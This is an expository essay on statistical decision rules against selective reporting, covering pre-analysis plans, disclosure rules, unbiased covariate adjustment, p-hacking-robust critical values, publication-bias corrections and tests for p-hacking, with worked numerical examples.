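With several hypotheses, the analyst has to divide the 5% significance level among them. Testing ten at 0.5% each raises the critical value from 1.645 to 2.58 and cuts the power against an effect of 2.5 standard errors from 80% to 47%. Researchers therefore drop hypotheses from their plans or merge related outcomes into one equally weighted index. Anderson and Magruder, in *Highly Powered Analysis Plans*, propose using data to choose better weights for the index and arranging the tests as a tree, in which some tests are run only if others reject. This directs more of the 5% towards the tests with the most power.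 The analyst still uses private knowledge to choose what to leave out, so the logic of the model carries over. But the proof doesn't, because the analyst may care more about rejecting one hypothesis than another, and then the analyst and the decision-maker no longer want the same thing from a valid plan.

### Referees and reputation

The model does not include referees. A referee who could find out which sites delivered results would remove the analyst's plausible deniability and, in the two-site example, allow the same power as a pre-analysis plan.

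A plan would still be useful when the analyst has other knowledge, such as a reason to expect a larger effect at the first site. If they could choose the weights after seeing both estimates, they would put most weight on the higher one. If they could choose any non-negative weights, a useless treatment would pass about 11% of the time, even though the referee had seen every number. A referee can prevent analysts from hiding results, but can't tell whether they chose the weights because of what they expected or because of what they found.

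Kasy and Spiess also assume that the analyst and the decision-maker interact only once. A company that expects to submit many drugs has more to lose if someone discovers a missing trial, so the prospect of future dealings may partly substitute for a plan. That prospect may also help the decision-maker keep to the rule and refuse a promising report when a registered result is missing. Kasy and Spiess leave open how far reviews and reputation can replace plans.

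### Peeking, dropouts and invented data

The guarantee on size depends heavily on the analyst writing the plan before seeing the data. Suppose the analyst has already seen *X*₁ = 0.36. They could name a test that rejects whenever *X*₁ lies between 0.30 and 0.43. If the treatment is useless, *X*₁ falls in that range 4.9% of the time, so the test is valid and the decision-maker would allow it, but it is certain to reject. For almost any data set, an analyst who has already seen it can find a valid test that rejects. A registry's time stamp shows when the analyst filed the plan but not when they first saw the data. The decision-maker can limit the damage by allowing only tests in which a higher estimate never makes rejection less likely, though this excludes a few honest analysts with unusual beliefs.

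Analysts can also learn about the results without looking at them. Suppose hospitals drop out of a trial when their first patients do badly, and the analyst writes the plan after the dropouts. In the extreme case, only hospitals with positive estimates remain. If the treatment has no effect, half of all estimates are positive, so a remaining hospital's result exceeds 1.645 with probability 10% instead of 5%. To prevent this, the analyst has to write the plan before enrolment. If the analyst registers the hospitals in it, the decision-maker counts each dropout as the worst possible result, and the overall error rate stays below 5%.

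A plan does not protect against fabrication, which the model excludes, and it can make fabrication more tempting. Suppose the analyst registered both sites, the second unexpectedly failed, and the first produced an estimate of 3.5. An honest report leads to refusal. The analyst could instead get the null rejected by inventing any value of *X*₂ above −1.17, and many such values would look disappointing and so arouse no suspicion.

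## Should the decision-maker dictate what may be reported?

Under a pre-analysis plan, analysts can still report whichever results they like, because the decision-maker assumes the worst about anything missing. A decision-maker can also make rules about the report, by demanding certain results or refusing to look at others. Ignoring true results about a drug can help a decision-maker who has time to check only a few.

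### One result out of two

*The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (Fishman and Hagerty, 1990) studies a party who can prove some but not all of what they know. It shows that rules limiting the party's choice of what to disclose can make the disclosure more informative.

Suppose a company has tested a drug against strokes and against heart attacks, and the drug either passes or fails each test. Half of all drugs are good. A good drug passes each test 80% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time, and the two results are independent given the drug's quality. The regulator knows that both tests took place but has time to check only one result. Refusing a good drug is as bad for the regulator as approving a bad one.

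| What the company shows | When the regulator approves | Good drugs refused | Bad drugs approved | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either result, as it chooses | Any pass | 4% | 64% | 34% |
| The stroke result only | A pass on strokes | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Both results (if the regulator had time) | Two passes | 36% | 16% | 26% |

A company that can choose which test result to report will report a pass whenever it has one. Most bad drugs pass at least one test, so a reported pass is weak evidence that a drug is good. The regulator still approves drugs with a reported pass, 60% of which are good. If the company has to report the stroke result, a pass is stronger evidence, and the regulator makes fewer mistakes.

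A sceptical regulator might achieve this without a rule. Suppose everyone expects companies to show the stroke result. If a company instead shows a pass on heart attacks, the regulator infers that the stroke test failed. Only 40% of drugs with that pattern are good, so the regulator refuses them. This is an equilibrium, but so is one in which the regulator approves any pass. A rule determines which equilibrium occurs.

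No other rule can bring the error rate below 30% as long as the regulator can check only one result. This follows from a principle in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004), which considers a speaker who wants a request accepted and a listener who can check one of two facts. The regulator would like to approve only drugs that passed both tests. But a drug that passed only the stroke test can produce the same stroke result as a drug that passed both, and likewise for heart attacks. The probabilities of a wrong decision on these three kinds of drug must therefore add up to at least one. The smallest increase in errors comes from approving one of the two kinds with a single pass, which adds 4 percentage points to the 26% error rate the regulator would have even with both results.

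### When choice helps

Di Tillio and colleagues found the opposite for normally distributed estimates. A reader who knows that the analyst had two estimates learns more from the better one than from one picked at random. The results differ because estimates come in degrees, so the reader can respond to the analyst's choice by requiring a stronger result.

In Glazer and Rubinstein's leading example, an employer wants to hire a worker whose performance scores in two previous jobs, each from 0 to 1, add up to at least 1. All pairs of scores are equally likely, and the employer has time to call only one of the previous bosses.

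- If the employer always calls the first boss and hires on a score of at least 1/2, a quarter of the decisions are wrong.
- If the worker chooses which boss the employer calls and the pass mark stays at 1/2, a quarter of the decisions are still wrong.
- If the worker chooses and the pass mark rises to 2/3, only a sixth are wrong, and Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better.

Letting the worker choose helps the employer only if the employer also raises the pass mark. The regulator in the drug example cannot do this, because a pass is already the best result a test can give.

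Sometimes the best rule is to make the speaker commit to a claim and then check part of it at random. Suppose a worker has three references, each equally likely to be good or bad, and the employer wants at least two good ones. The employer can ask the worker to name two good references, then call one of them, chosen by a coin toss. A worker with only one good reference can name it and a bad one, and gets the job half the time. This rule gets 3/16 of decisions wrong, while the best rule without the coin toss gets a quarter wrong. A regulator who lacks the time to verify every result could audit applications in the same way.

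### Why analysts' choice of control variables matters

A regulator loses little by forbidding a company to choose between two tests, because the company knows nothing about the tests that the regulator doesn't. Other choices draw on the analyst's expertise, such as how to adjust an experiment's estimate for *control variables* (or covariates), which are facts about the participants like age or past earnings. If the treated group happens to contain more high earners, a good adjustment corrects for this imbalance and makes the estimate more precise. But there are many ways to adjust, and an analyst who tries several can report the one whose result they like best.

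*Identification Design* (Rosenthal 2026) cites a study by Lenz and Sahn of observational papers in the *American Journal of Political Science*. In over 30% of the sampled papers, the results were significant only because the analysts had included control variables. The controls had mostly made the estimated effects larger rather than more precise, and the papers neither disclosed nor justified the increase.

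Analysts may also want a particular answer whether or not it is significant. Borjas and Breznau (2024), in *Ideological Bias in Estimates of the Impact of Immigration*, examined an experiment in which research teams estimated how immigration affects public support for social programmes. Teams of pro-immigration researchers found more positive effects than anti-immigration teams did, because the teams designed their analyses differently. When other participants refereed the methods, they gave lower scores to teams with strong views on either side.

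A decision-maker can stop this by banning adjustments or by allowing only one simple regression, as conventional pre-analysis plans often do. But this discards what the analyst knows about which variables matter. Spiess (2025), in *Optimal Estimation When Researcher and Social Preferences Are Misaligned*, looks for a rule that uses this knowledge without letting the analyst steer the estimate.

### Fixing the bias

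An estimator is a procedure that turns data into an estimate. Its *bias* is the difference between the truth and its average estimate across all the ways chance could have assigned people to treatment. Under Spiess's rule, the decision-maker sets the bias, usually at zero, and the analyst may choose any estimator with that bias but must do so before seeing the full data.

Suppose a pill lowers blood pressure by 3 points, but the company wants to report 10, and its loss is the square of the gap between the estimate and 10. On average this loss equals

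(average estimate − 10)² + variance of the estimate.

Without a rule, the company would choose an "estimator" that gives 10 whatever the data show, and lose nothing. With an unbiased estimator, the average estimate has to be 3, so the first term is fixed at 49 and the company can reduce only the variance. A decision-maker who wants the estimate to be close to the truth also wants the variance to be as low as possible, so both prefer the same unbiased estimator. The company doesn't need to know that the true effect is 3, because the argument works for any true effect.

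The rule builds on a result by the economist Alexander Frankel about a head teacher who lets a class teacher do the grading. If the teacher wants to give every student the same number of extra marks, the head can fix the class average. The teacher then can't raise everyone's marks, and will give the better marks to the better students.

An honest analyst with good prior knowledge could often get closer to the truth by letting the estimate lean towards what they already believe, accepting some bias for a lower variance. They can't do this if the decision-maker fixes the bias. The 2018 working version of Spiess's article proves that the decision-maker should forgo this gain when planning for the worst kind of analyst. An analyst who is free to set the bias according to their beliefs could instead set it to favour the result they want, and the worst-case analyst would do so until the whole improvement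 was undone. A decision-maker who has some idea of the likely effect can still build in a lean towards it, provided that they choose the lean themselves and in advance.

### Why unbiased estimators split the sample

Spiess uses a job-training programme to show what an unbiased adjustment looks like. A worker would earn $1,190 with the training and $1,080 without it, so the effect is $110. A coin toss decides whether the worker gets the training, and the analyst sees only one of the two earnings figures. If *p* is the chance of training, *d* is 1 for a worker who gets it and 0 otherwise, *y* is the worker's earnings and *ŷ* is a guess at those earnings, the estimate for this worker is

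(*d* − *p*) / (*p*(1 − *p*)) × (*y* − *ŷ*).

With a fair coin, this is twice the value of earnings minus the guess, with the sign flipped if the worker did not get the training.

| The analyst's guess | Estimate if trained | Estimate if not trained | Average | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $0 (no adjustment) | $2,380 | −$2,160 | $110 | $2,270 |
| $500 | $1,380 | −$1,160 | $110 | $1,270 |
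| $1,100 | $180 | $40 | $110 | $70 |
| $1,000 if trained, $1,200 if not | $380 | $240 | $310 | $70 |

In the first three rows, changing the guess moves the two possible estimates by the same amount in opposite directions, so the average stays at $110. The standard error is much lower with a good guess than with a bad one. In the last row, the analyst knows whether the worker got the training and adjusts the guess accordingly, which raises the average to $310. The guess is therefore safe only if it doesn't depend on the worker's own treatment or earnings. The analyst may base it on the worker's age, education and past earnings, and on anything about the other workers.

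The estimate for the whole experiment is the average of these individual estimates. Spiess proves that when the chance of treatment is known, every unbiased estimator of the average effect has this form, with each person's adjustment based only on data from other people. (If the experiment fixes the number of treated people instead, the adjustments have to leave out people in pairs, one treated and one not.) A decision-maker who requires zero bias therefore requires a kind of *sample splitting*, in which the analyst builds the adjustment on one part of the data and applies it to another. Ordinary regression generally fails this requirement because it uses each person's own outcome to calculate that person's adjustment.

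### What this allows beyond a rigid plan

Under this rule, a pre-analysis plan can name a machine-learning algorithm instead of listing the control variables. The algorithm can search thousands of models for the one that best predicts earnings, as long as it leaves out each worker when predicting that worker's earnings. The search can make the estimate more precise but cannot bias it.

The plan can even leave the search to human judgement. Spiess (2023), in *Econometrics with Misaligned Preferences*, a set of lecture slides, illustrates a scheme of this kind. With two researchers it works as follows:

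1. The plan divides the participants into two halves and gives each researcher the data from one half.
2. Each researcher tries as many models as they like, without recording them, and hands in a formula for predicting outcomes.
3. The analyst uses each formula to adjust the outcomes of the half that its author has not seen, then combines the two halves.

If the two researchers do not share what they learn about their data, neither can bias the result, whatever they hope to find. Even one researcher with access to part of the data can improve on a simple plan. With two, under fairly mild conditions, the estimate becomes as precise as any method allows in large samples.

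Many clinical trials are not large, and sample splitting can substantially reduce precision in small trials. Different random splits can also lead to different conclusions. *Adjusting for Many Covariates in Randomized Clinical Trials with GLMs* (2026) avoids sample splitting for both reasons. The second matters more for selective reporting, because an analyst who can redraw the split can choose among the results, so the plan must fix the split too. Leaving out one person at a time involves no random split, but the analyst then has to specify the algorithm in advance or find a separate researcher for every participant.

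Fixing the bias also fails to align analysts who hope to find no effect. Spiess shows that it works for those who want an estimate near some target and, in large samples, for those who want a low p-value or a small standard error. But a company testing whether its drug has a side effect would rather have a noisy estimate, and can get one by choosing a very poor adjustment, such as the $500 guess in the table. To prevent this, the decision-maker would have to limit the variance as well.

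### Hiding a variable instead of a test

Spiess assumes an experiment with random assignment. Without random assignment, selective reporting can mislead even when there is no noise to exploit. For example, economists who fit theoretical models to data often choose by hand which features of the data (called *moments*) the model has to match. *The Incredible Flexibility of Moment Matching* (2026) shows that an analyst can make any value of a model's parameter the only one that fits by picking the right moments, often with little increase in the standard error. This is possible even with unlimited data. The paper discusses restricting the choice of moments, asking analysts to justify it, or having them commit to their choice beforehand.

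Rosenthal studies an analyst who has unlimited data and reports nothing false, but chooses how much detail to disclose. The decision-maker is a policymaker who must choose a treatment and has no prior beliefs about which is better. For each treatment, the policymaker works out the worst average outcome consistent with what the analyst disclosed, then picks the treatment whose worst case is best.

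Rosenthal's example has a treatment, an outcome and one covariate, each with two possible values. Suppose that the outcome is recovery, the covariate is how severe the illness is, and there are 1,000 patients:

| | Untreated | Treated |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 400 patients, 0 recover | 100 patients, 0 recover |
| Mild cases | 100 patients, 50 recover | 400 patients, 100 recover |
| All patients | 500 patients, 50 recover | 500 patients, 100 recover |

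Doctors mostly gave the treatment to mild cases. In the model, chance decided who got it within each level of severity, so the two columns are comparable row by row. No severe case recovers, with or without the treatment. Among mild cases, half recover without it and only a quarter with it. Half of all patients are mild cases, so the overall recovery rate would be ½ × 0.5 = 0.25 if nobody had the treatment and ½ × 0.25 = 0.125 if everybody did. A policymaker who sees the whole table declines to treat.

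Now suppose that the analyst wants the treatment adopted and discloses only the bottom row. The recovery rate looks twice as high with the treatment, 20% against 10%. The policymaker knows that the two groups may differ and considers the worst case, in which the treated and untreated patients are almost entirely different kinds of people, and neither option produces any recoveries among the kind that didn't receive it. Each recovery rate then applies to only half the population, so the average is 5% without the treatment and 10% with it. The cautious policymaker therefore adopts a treatment that halves the number of recoveries.

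The analyst can do this while hiding much less. Suppose the report contains the full table except for the number of the 100 untreated mild cases that recovered. The policymaker can calculate that the recovery rate with treatment is exactly 0.125, but the rate without treatment could be as low as zero, if none of those 100 recovered. In this worst-case comparison the treatment looks clearly better, and the report looks almost complete.

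### Why worst-case reasoning protects a test but not a treatment choice

Rosenthal proves that an analyst can get any option chosen, whatever the truth, exactly when all the options have the same worst case. Treatments always have the same worst case when only the outcome matters, because before any data arrive, everyone might have the worst outcome under any of them. The result holds for any number of treatments, outcomes and covariates, and the analyst never needs to hide more than one independent number. The analyst discloses everything about the preferred treatment and withholds just enough about the others that they could all be as bad as possible.

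Worst-case reasoning works in a hypothesis test because not rejecting is a safe option. Under the rule of Kasy and Spiess, doubt about a missing result can only lead the decision-maker not to reject, and the rule assigns no loss to that. A policymaker choosing between treatments has no safe option, because patients who don't get a given treatment also recover at some unknown rate. Assuming the worst about missing data counts against whichever treatment the data concern, and the analyst decides which treatment that is.

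Knowing what the analyst wants doesn't help this policymaker. If the missing number had been 0 instead of 50, the analyst would have had no reason to reveal it, because the policymaker was going to choose the treatment anyway. So the silence is consistent with every possible value. Rosenthal proves this in general, and it means the unravelling Milgrom describes never starts.

Disclosure would start if the policymaker were willing to form beliefs. A policymaker who thought every number from 0 to 100 equally likely would expect 50 recoveries, estimate the untreated recovery rate at 0.25 and refuse the treatment. An analyst with a number below 25 would then want to show it, and silence would mean that the number was higher. Regulators often avoid relying on prior beliefs because people disagree about them, but here doing without them makes the policymaker easier to mislead.

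In some cases it helps the policymaker to minimise *regret* instead, the gap between the outcome they get and the best one available. If the analyst discloses everything but one number, treating could be up to 37.5 percentage points worse than not treating, while not treating could be up to 12.5 points worse than treating, so the policymaker rightly declines to treat. But if the analyst discloses only the bottom row, the figures are 45 and 55 points, and the policymaker treats. Rosenthal shows that an analyst can get a regret-minimising policymaker to choose any single treatment, by withholding everything if necessary. The analyst loses this power over a policymaker who is willing to choose by lottery, but few real policymakers are.

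Costs can also break the tie between the worst cases. If the policymaker values the cost of treating one patient at 0.2 of a recovery, the treatment in this example is worth at most 0.125 − 0.2 = −0.075, while not treating is worth at least zero. Nothing the analyst discloses could then get the treatment adopted. If the cost were only 0.1, the analyst could still get it adopted by hiding the one number.

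### Naming what the report must contain

A policymaker can avoid all this by requiring the full table and refusing to change the treatment without it. This gives the policymaker a safe option, which the choice between treatments lacked. An analyst who wants the treatment adopted then gains nothing by leaving out how severe the illness was or what happened to the untreated mild cases.

The policymaker has to name the outcomes that must be reported as well as the variables. If a coin toss had decided who got the treatment in this example, the bottom row would be enough to compare the treatments correctly, and hiding severity would not matter. But Rosenthal notes that the analyst's method still works when the policymaker knows exactly how patients came to be treated. Even in a randomised trial, an analyst could mislead the policymaker by hiding the recoveries among the untreated mild cases.

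The FDA's 2023 guidance recommends that companies specify their covariate adjustments before they can compare the groups, and the CONSORT 2025 statement, a reporting standard for randomised trials, covers departures from the planned outcomes and analyses. Both let the analyst choose what goes in the plan, so they expose an analyst who drops a variable after seeing the results, but not one who knew from the start that disease severity would undermine the comparison and left it out. A regulator could prevent this by specifying the variables itself, but it would have to know which ones matter, and for a new disease the analyst may be the only person who does.

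The regulator also has to enforce the list even when an analyst says the hospitals never recorded severity. As with missing trial sites, the excuse will sometimes be true, so some good treatments will have to wait for another study.

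## Can stricter thresholds or corrected estimates undo the damage?

Many papers have no pre-analysis plan and no outside rule about which results to report. Readers can require a stronger result before believing the claim, or adjust the published estimate downward. Either way, they have to allow for how long the analyst searched for a favorable result, and analysts may search longer when readers require stronger results.

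### Searching until something is significant

McCloskey and Michaillat (2022), in *Incentive-Compatible Critical Values*, look for a critical value that keeps its advertised error rate after analysts respond to it. In their model, an analyst runs an experiment and, if the result disappoints, can run it again on new participants. The results are independent draws from the same distribution, and the analyst reports only the best one. The search ends at a random deadline, which can represent lost funding, a departing co-author or a spent budget. The chance that the analyst finishes the next experiment in time, γ, stays the same however long the search has lasted.

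Deciding when to quit a random sequence is a problem of *optimal stopping*. Because experiments cost the analyst nothing and a significant result is worth more than an insignificant one, the analyst's best strategy is to keep running them until one is significant.

- While every result so far is insignificant, the analyst should carry on. They can always fall back on what they have, so another attempt cannot lower the payoff and may raise it.
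- After a significant result, the analyst should stop, because no report is worth more.

The size of the rewards makes no difference, as long as significance pays better.

The error rate follows from the same reasoning. Let *S* be the chance that one experiment is significant when the null hypothesis is true, and *e* the chance that an analyst who has just finished an experiment, but not yet looked at the result, ends up with a significant report. The result is significant with probability *S*. If it isn't, the analyst finishes another experiment with probability γ and is back in the same position. So

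*e* = *S* + (1 − *S*)γ*e*, which gives *e* = *S* / (1 − γ(1 − *S*)).

The published version, *Critical Values Robust to P-hacking* (McCloskey and Michaillat, 2024), derives the same formula. If *S* is 5% and γ is 80%, the error rate is 0.05/0.24, or about 21%.

To bring *e* down to a chosen level α, the decision-maker solves the formula for *S*:

*S* = α(1 − γ) / (1 − αγ).

With α at 5% and γ at 80%, each experiment has to pass at about the 1% level, one fifth of the nominal level. The critical value rises from 1.645 to 2.31 for a one-sided test. For a two-sided test, which counts effects in either direction, McCloskey and Michaillat report 2.57 in place of 1.96. (The formula gives 2.56.)

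The usual Bonferroni correction for multiple tests divides the significance level by the number of tests. At a critical value of 1.645, the analyst with a γ of 80% starts 4.2 experiments on average when the null is true, counting one that the deadline may cut short. Dividing 5% by 4.2 gives 1.2%. But significant results are rarer at that level, so the analyst searches longer and the error rate is 5.7%. To bring it down to 5%, the decision-maker has to divide by 4.8, the average number of attempts under the stricter critical value. Correcting for the old number of attempts leaves a larger error when attempts are easier. With a γ of 99%, the error rate would be 23%.

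The new critical value therefore doesn't discourage p-hacking. Analysts do slightly more of it, and the threshold allows for that.

### When another attempt is cheap

Everything depends on γ:

| Chance of finishing another experiment | Error rate at 1.645 | One-sided critical value for a 5% error rate | Average attempts at that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 1.645 | 1 |
| 50% | 10% | 1.95 | 2 |
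| 73% | 16% | 2.19 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 21% | 2.31 | 4.8 |
| 91% | 36% | 2.59 | 10 |
| 99% | 84% | 3.28 | 95 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 3.88 | 950 |

As γ approaches 100%, the critical value rises without limit, because an analyst who never has to stop will eventually pass any fixed threshold.

McCloskey and Michaillat estimate γ from the share of studies that never produced a result, because their model treats these as studies whose deadline arrived during the first experiment. Of 249 social-science studies funded by the US National Science Foundation, 23 produced no results, which gives a γ of 91%. Another 45 were never written up, and counting those too lowers γ to 73%. In medicine, counting only approved studies that never started gives 85.6%, and adding those that stopped early gives 76.5%. The 2022 paper uses 80% for both fields. In the published abstract, McCloskey and Michaillat give the one-fifth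 rule only for medical science.

The 73% estimate of γ is doubtful. McCloskey and Michaillat argue that outside events probably ended the 45 unwritten studies, since an unwritten study does nothing for a researcher's career and some of the 45 had significant results. But they also cite figures from the same research project showing that researchers left 65% of the studies with insignificant results unwritten, compared with 4% of those with strongly significant results. Many of the 45 therefore probably went unwritten because of selective reporting, not a deadline. Leaving out the 45 puts γ at 91% and the critical value at 2.59.

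More fundamentally, these figures measure how often a whole study gets finished. Analysts more often rerun the analysis than the experiment, and rerunning an analysis may take minutes. In Kasy and Spiess's ten-site example, an analyst who has all the results can try 1,023 possible reports and is unlikely to run out of time.

Repeated analyses of the same data tend to succeed or fail together, so each one helps the analyst less than a new experiment would. McCloskey and Michaillat prove that, for a given γ, their critical value keeps the error rate at or below 5% whenever earlier failures don't make the next success more likely. If the test statistics are normally distributed, this condition holds when no two of them are negatively correlated. McCloskey and Michaillat show that this is usually the case when analysts add participants, drop outliers, or change control variables or instruments.

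There are two opposing forces, and the calibration doesn't show which is stronger. For an analyst with a γ of 99% facing a critical value of 2.31, a useless treatment would pass 51% of the time if every attempt were independent and 1% of the time if the attempts were perfectly correlated. Most reanalysis falls in between.

McCloskey and Michaillat suggest higher critical values for fields in which p-hacking is easy, and for research teams with more time, money or staff. They find it reassuring that the one-sided critical value rises only from 2.19 to 2.59 across their whole range for γ, from 73% to 91%. But the error rate is more sensitive to γ than the critical value is. A team with a γ of 95% that faces a threshold of 2.31 has an error rate of 17%. A regulator who set thresholds team by team would need to know each team's γ, and every team would have a reason to understate its resources.

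The threshold can also be too strict when experiments cost the analyst money. With a γ of 80%, raising the critical value to 2.31 cuts a useless pill's chance of success on each further attempt from 4% to 0.8%. An analyst who pays for their own experiments might stop trying at those odds, and the error rate would then drop below 5%.

### What honest analysts pay

An analyst who runs one trial and reports the result either way now has to pass a 1% test. In the blood pressure example, a pill that lowers blood pressure by 2.5 standard errors passed 80% of the time with a threshold of 1.645, but passes 57% of the time with a threshold of 2.31. Getting back to 80% would take about 60% more patients, or 160 in each group instead of 100.

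A stricter threshold hurts the persistent analyst less than the honest one. With a γ of 80%, someone who tests the same pill repeatedly gets it approved 95% of the time at the old critical value and 87% at the new one. The advantage of p-hacking over honesty doubles, from 15 percentage points to 30. If honest analysts respond to incentives, some of them will start p-hacking.

The stricter threshold gives an error rate of exactly 5% only when everyone p-hacks. In a survey of American psychologists by Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec, which McCloskey and Michaillat cite, 46% admitted to selectively reporting studies that "worked". If, very roughly, 46% of analysts search as in the model and the rest run one test, a critical value of about 2.08 would keep the overall error rate at 5%, and honest analysts would lose less power than under the stricter threshold. But this works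 only if the other 54% stay honest, and raising the threshold at all gives them more reason to p-hack.

In 2018, a large group of researchers led by Daniel Benjamin proposed lowering the significance level from 5% to 0.5%. By McCloskey and Michaillat's formula, this is the right correction if γ is about 90%. If γ is lower, the error rate will be below 5% and honest analysts will lose more power than necessary.

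McCloskey and Michaillat think their critical values are most useful where plans work badly, in exploratory research and with existing data. They would also use these values alongside plans, because a plan for one experiment does not stop an analyst from running the experiment several times. This problem arises when the analyst can file a new plan for each attempt, but not under the plans of Kasy and Spiess, which name every site at the start and count a missing site as a failure.

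Even if the threshold works, it holds the error rate at 5% only among the studies analysts report, and journals don't print all of those. If a journal is 30 times as likely to print a significant result as an insignificant one, about 60% of the studies it prints on useless treatments will report a significant effect.

### Marking down the estimate

The figure of 30 comes from Andrews and Kasy (2017), *Identification of and correction for publication bias*. They estimate how a result affects its chance of publication, then use that estimate to correct the published numbers.

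One of their methods uses replications, in which a second team repeats a published experiment with the same number of new participants. Without selection, pairs in which only the original is significant would be as common as pairs in which only the replication is. If journals are ten times as likely to publish significant results, the first kind of pair will be ten times as common as the second. The other method needs only the original studies and assumes that precise and imprecise studies examine effects of the same size on average. Imprecise studies should then produce the same spread of estimates as precise ones, plus extra noise, and estimates missing from that spread indicate selection.

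Once the publication rule is known, a reader can correct each study separately. The reader calculates how published estimates would be distributed for each possible true effect, then takes as the corrected estimate the effect for which the study's published estimate would be the median. A similar calculation corrects the 95% confidence interval, a range built by a method that captures the true effect 95% of the time.

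Andrews and Kasy's running example is a journal that prints every result significant at the two-sided 5% level and a tenth of the others. For blood pressure trials with a standard error of 2 points, the correction gives:

| Published fall in blood pressure | Usual 95% interval | Corrected estimate | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 0.1 to 7.9 | 1.4 | −1.2 to 6.1 |
| 5 points | 1.1 to 8.9 | 3.7 | −0.4 to 8.7 |
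| 10 points | 6.1 to 13.9 | 10.0 | 6.0 to 13.9 |

A result that only just passed loses almost two thirds of its size, and a very strong one hardly changes.

Andrews and Kasy apply this to 18 laboratory experiments in economics that another team had replicated. They estimate that insignificant results were 2.9% as likely to be published as significant ones. The correction raises the number of confidence intervals that include zero from two to twelve. The corrected estimates are also fairly close to the replication results, which is some evidence that the correction works. However, the replicators had chosen the most important significant finding in each paper, so the 2.9% reflects their choice as well as the journals'. The strength of selection also varies by topic. In research on minimum wages, journals seem about three times as likely to publish significant job losses as insignificant results,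 but they show no clear preference for significance in studies of deworming programmes.

Andrews and Kasy estimate a rule that combines the choices of analysts and journals, and they don't try to separate the two. They don't need to if the analyst responds to each insignificant result by drawing again with probability γ. At each attempt, this analyst stops with a significant result with probability *S* and with an insignificant one with probability (1 − *S*)(1 − γ). A γ of 90% therefore thins out insignificant results exactly as much as a journal that prints a tenth of them. The error rate among published studies has the same formula in both cases, and the same critical value, 2.79 for a two-sided test, would bring it back to 5%.

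The correction does not account for slow p-hacking, which nudges an estimate over the significance threshold, because it assumes that estimates are normally distributed around the true value before selection. Nudging violates that assumption. Cai and colleagues built their model on Andrews and Kasy's setting to allow for slow p-hacking.

McCloskey and Michaillat object that earlier corrections for p-hacking take the analyst's behaviour as fixed. Andrews and Kasy acknowledge that their correction has a similar limit, since it takes the publication rule as given, and they advise journals not to build it into their standards. In the running example, the corrected interval excludes zero only if the test statistic is above about 2.69. If the journal made that its new threshold, analysts would search until they passed 2.69, and results just above it would be as suspect as results just above 1.96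 are now. Readers can use the correction safely as long as the analyst's rewards depend on the uncorrected result. If promotion committees began to count corrected estimates, analysts would have reason to aim for those.

### Can p-values reveal p-hacking?

Both remedies depend on knowing how much p-hacking occurs, which researchers have tried to find out by plotting the p-values of many studies together. *The Power of Tests for Detecting p-Hacking* (Elliott, Kudrin and Wüthrich, 2024) examines how well this works. If nobody p-hacks and journals don't select which results to publish, the curve of p-values for the common kinds of test has no jumps and never rises as p increases, whatever the true effects are.

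The height of the curve also has an upper limit at each p-value. Let *z* be the one-sided critical value for a p-value of *p*. If no treatment has any effect, all p-values are equally common and the height is 1 throughout. If the true effect is *h* standard errors, the height at *p* is exp(*hz* − *h*²/2). This is largest when *h* equals *z*, so no mixture of honestly reported studies can raise the curve above exp(*z*²/2). The limit is 3.87 at a p-value of 0.05 and 1.71 at 0.15.

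P-hacking doesn't always push the curve above this ceiling at low p-values. Suppose every treatment is useless, and every analyst runs two independent tests and reports the lower p-value. The curve then has a height of 2(1 − *p*), which is 1.90 at 0.05 and 1.70 at 0.15. It falls smoothly and exceeds the ceiling only at p-values above 0.15, which Elliott and colleagues leave out of their tests. If each analyst ran five independent tests, the heights at those two p-values would be 4.07 and 2.61, which no set of honest studies could produce.

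Elliott and colleagues simulated large sets of studies in which no treatment had any effect and half the analysts p-hacked. Some stopped at the first p-value below 0.05, and others tried every analysis and reported the lowest p-value. The table shows how often three tests at the 5% level detected the p-hacking. The first test, which is widely used, compares two narrow bands of p-values just below 0.05. The second looks for a jump at 0.05. The third combines the ceiling with the requirements that the curve never rises and that it flattens out as it falls.

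| What analysts varied | What they reported | Bands below 0.05 | Jump at 0.05 | Combined test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control variables | First significant result | 8% | 26% | 70% |
| Control variables | Lowest p-value | 3% | 5% | 5% |
| Instruments | First significant result | 7% | 19% | 95% |
| Instruments | Lowest p-value | 5% | 4% | 14% |
| Standard errors in time series | First significant result | 22% | 15% | 22% |
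| Standard errors in time series | Lowest p-value | 3% | 4% | 8% |

Each test is meant to raise a false alarm 5% of the time, so a figure near 5% means it detects essentially nothing. The widely used test does best when analysts vary how they calculate standard errors, because this is slow p-hacking, which piles results up just under the threshold. Analysts who report their lowest p-value leave no pile and no jump, and most of them go undetected by all three tests. The combined test is more likely to detect them when they have more control variables or instruments to choose from.

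Some researchers compare the number of test statistics just above and just below 1.96. Elliott and colleagues leave these tests out because a cluster of real effects can produce the same pattern as selective reporting, and because the tests do not control the false alarm rate.

Selective publication makes all of this harder to interpret. When Elliott and colleagues made journals ten times as likely to publish significant results as others, the combined test rejected more than 99% of the time in every row of the table, including those where it had detected almost nothing. The rejections were mostly due to the journals' selection. A literature can therefore fail the test with little p-hacking or pass it with a great deal, and a regulator can't use either outcome to find the value of γ needed to set a critical value.

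## Can weak claims be made unprofitable to test?

The analysts in McCloskey and Michaillat's model pay nothing for experiments, so they keep running them until one succeeds. A large drug trial costs tens of millions of dollars, which the company has to spend before it knows the result. If a useless drug has a small enough chance of passing, a company that knows its drug is useless will expect to lose money on the trial and won't run it.

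Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, turns this into a rule for choosing the size of a test. The model has four steps:

1. The regulator announces which trial results will lead to approval, and commits to this rule.
2. The company, which knows how good its drug is, decides whether to pay *c* for a trial.
3. The company and the regulator both see the result.
4. The regulator applies the rule. An approval is worth *b* to the company.

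The company runs the trial only if the chance of approval times *b* exceeds *c*. A company with a useless drug therefore gains nothing if the test's size is at most *c*/*b*. Suppose a trial costs *c* = $50 million and approval is worth *b* = $1,000 million, so *c*/*b* is 5%. Under a 5% test, a useless drug brings in 0.05 × 1,000 = $50 million on average, which only covers the cost. A harmful drug passes less often and loses money. Under a 10% test, a useless drug would make an average profit of $50 million, so companies would have a reason to test drugs they know don't work. An effective drug that passes 80% of the time makes an average profit of $750 million under the 5% test.

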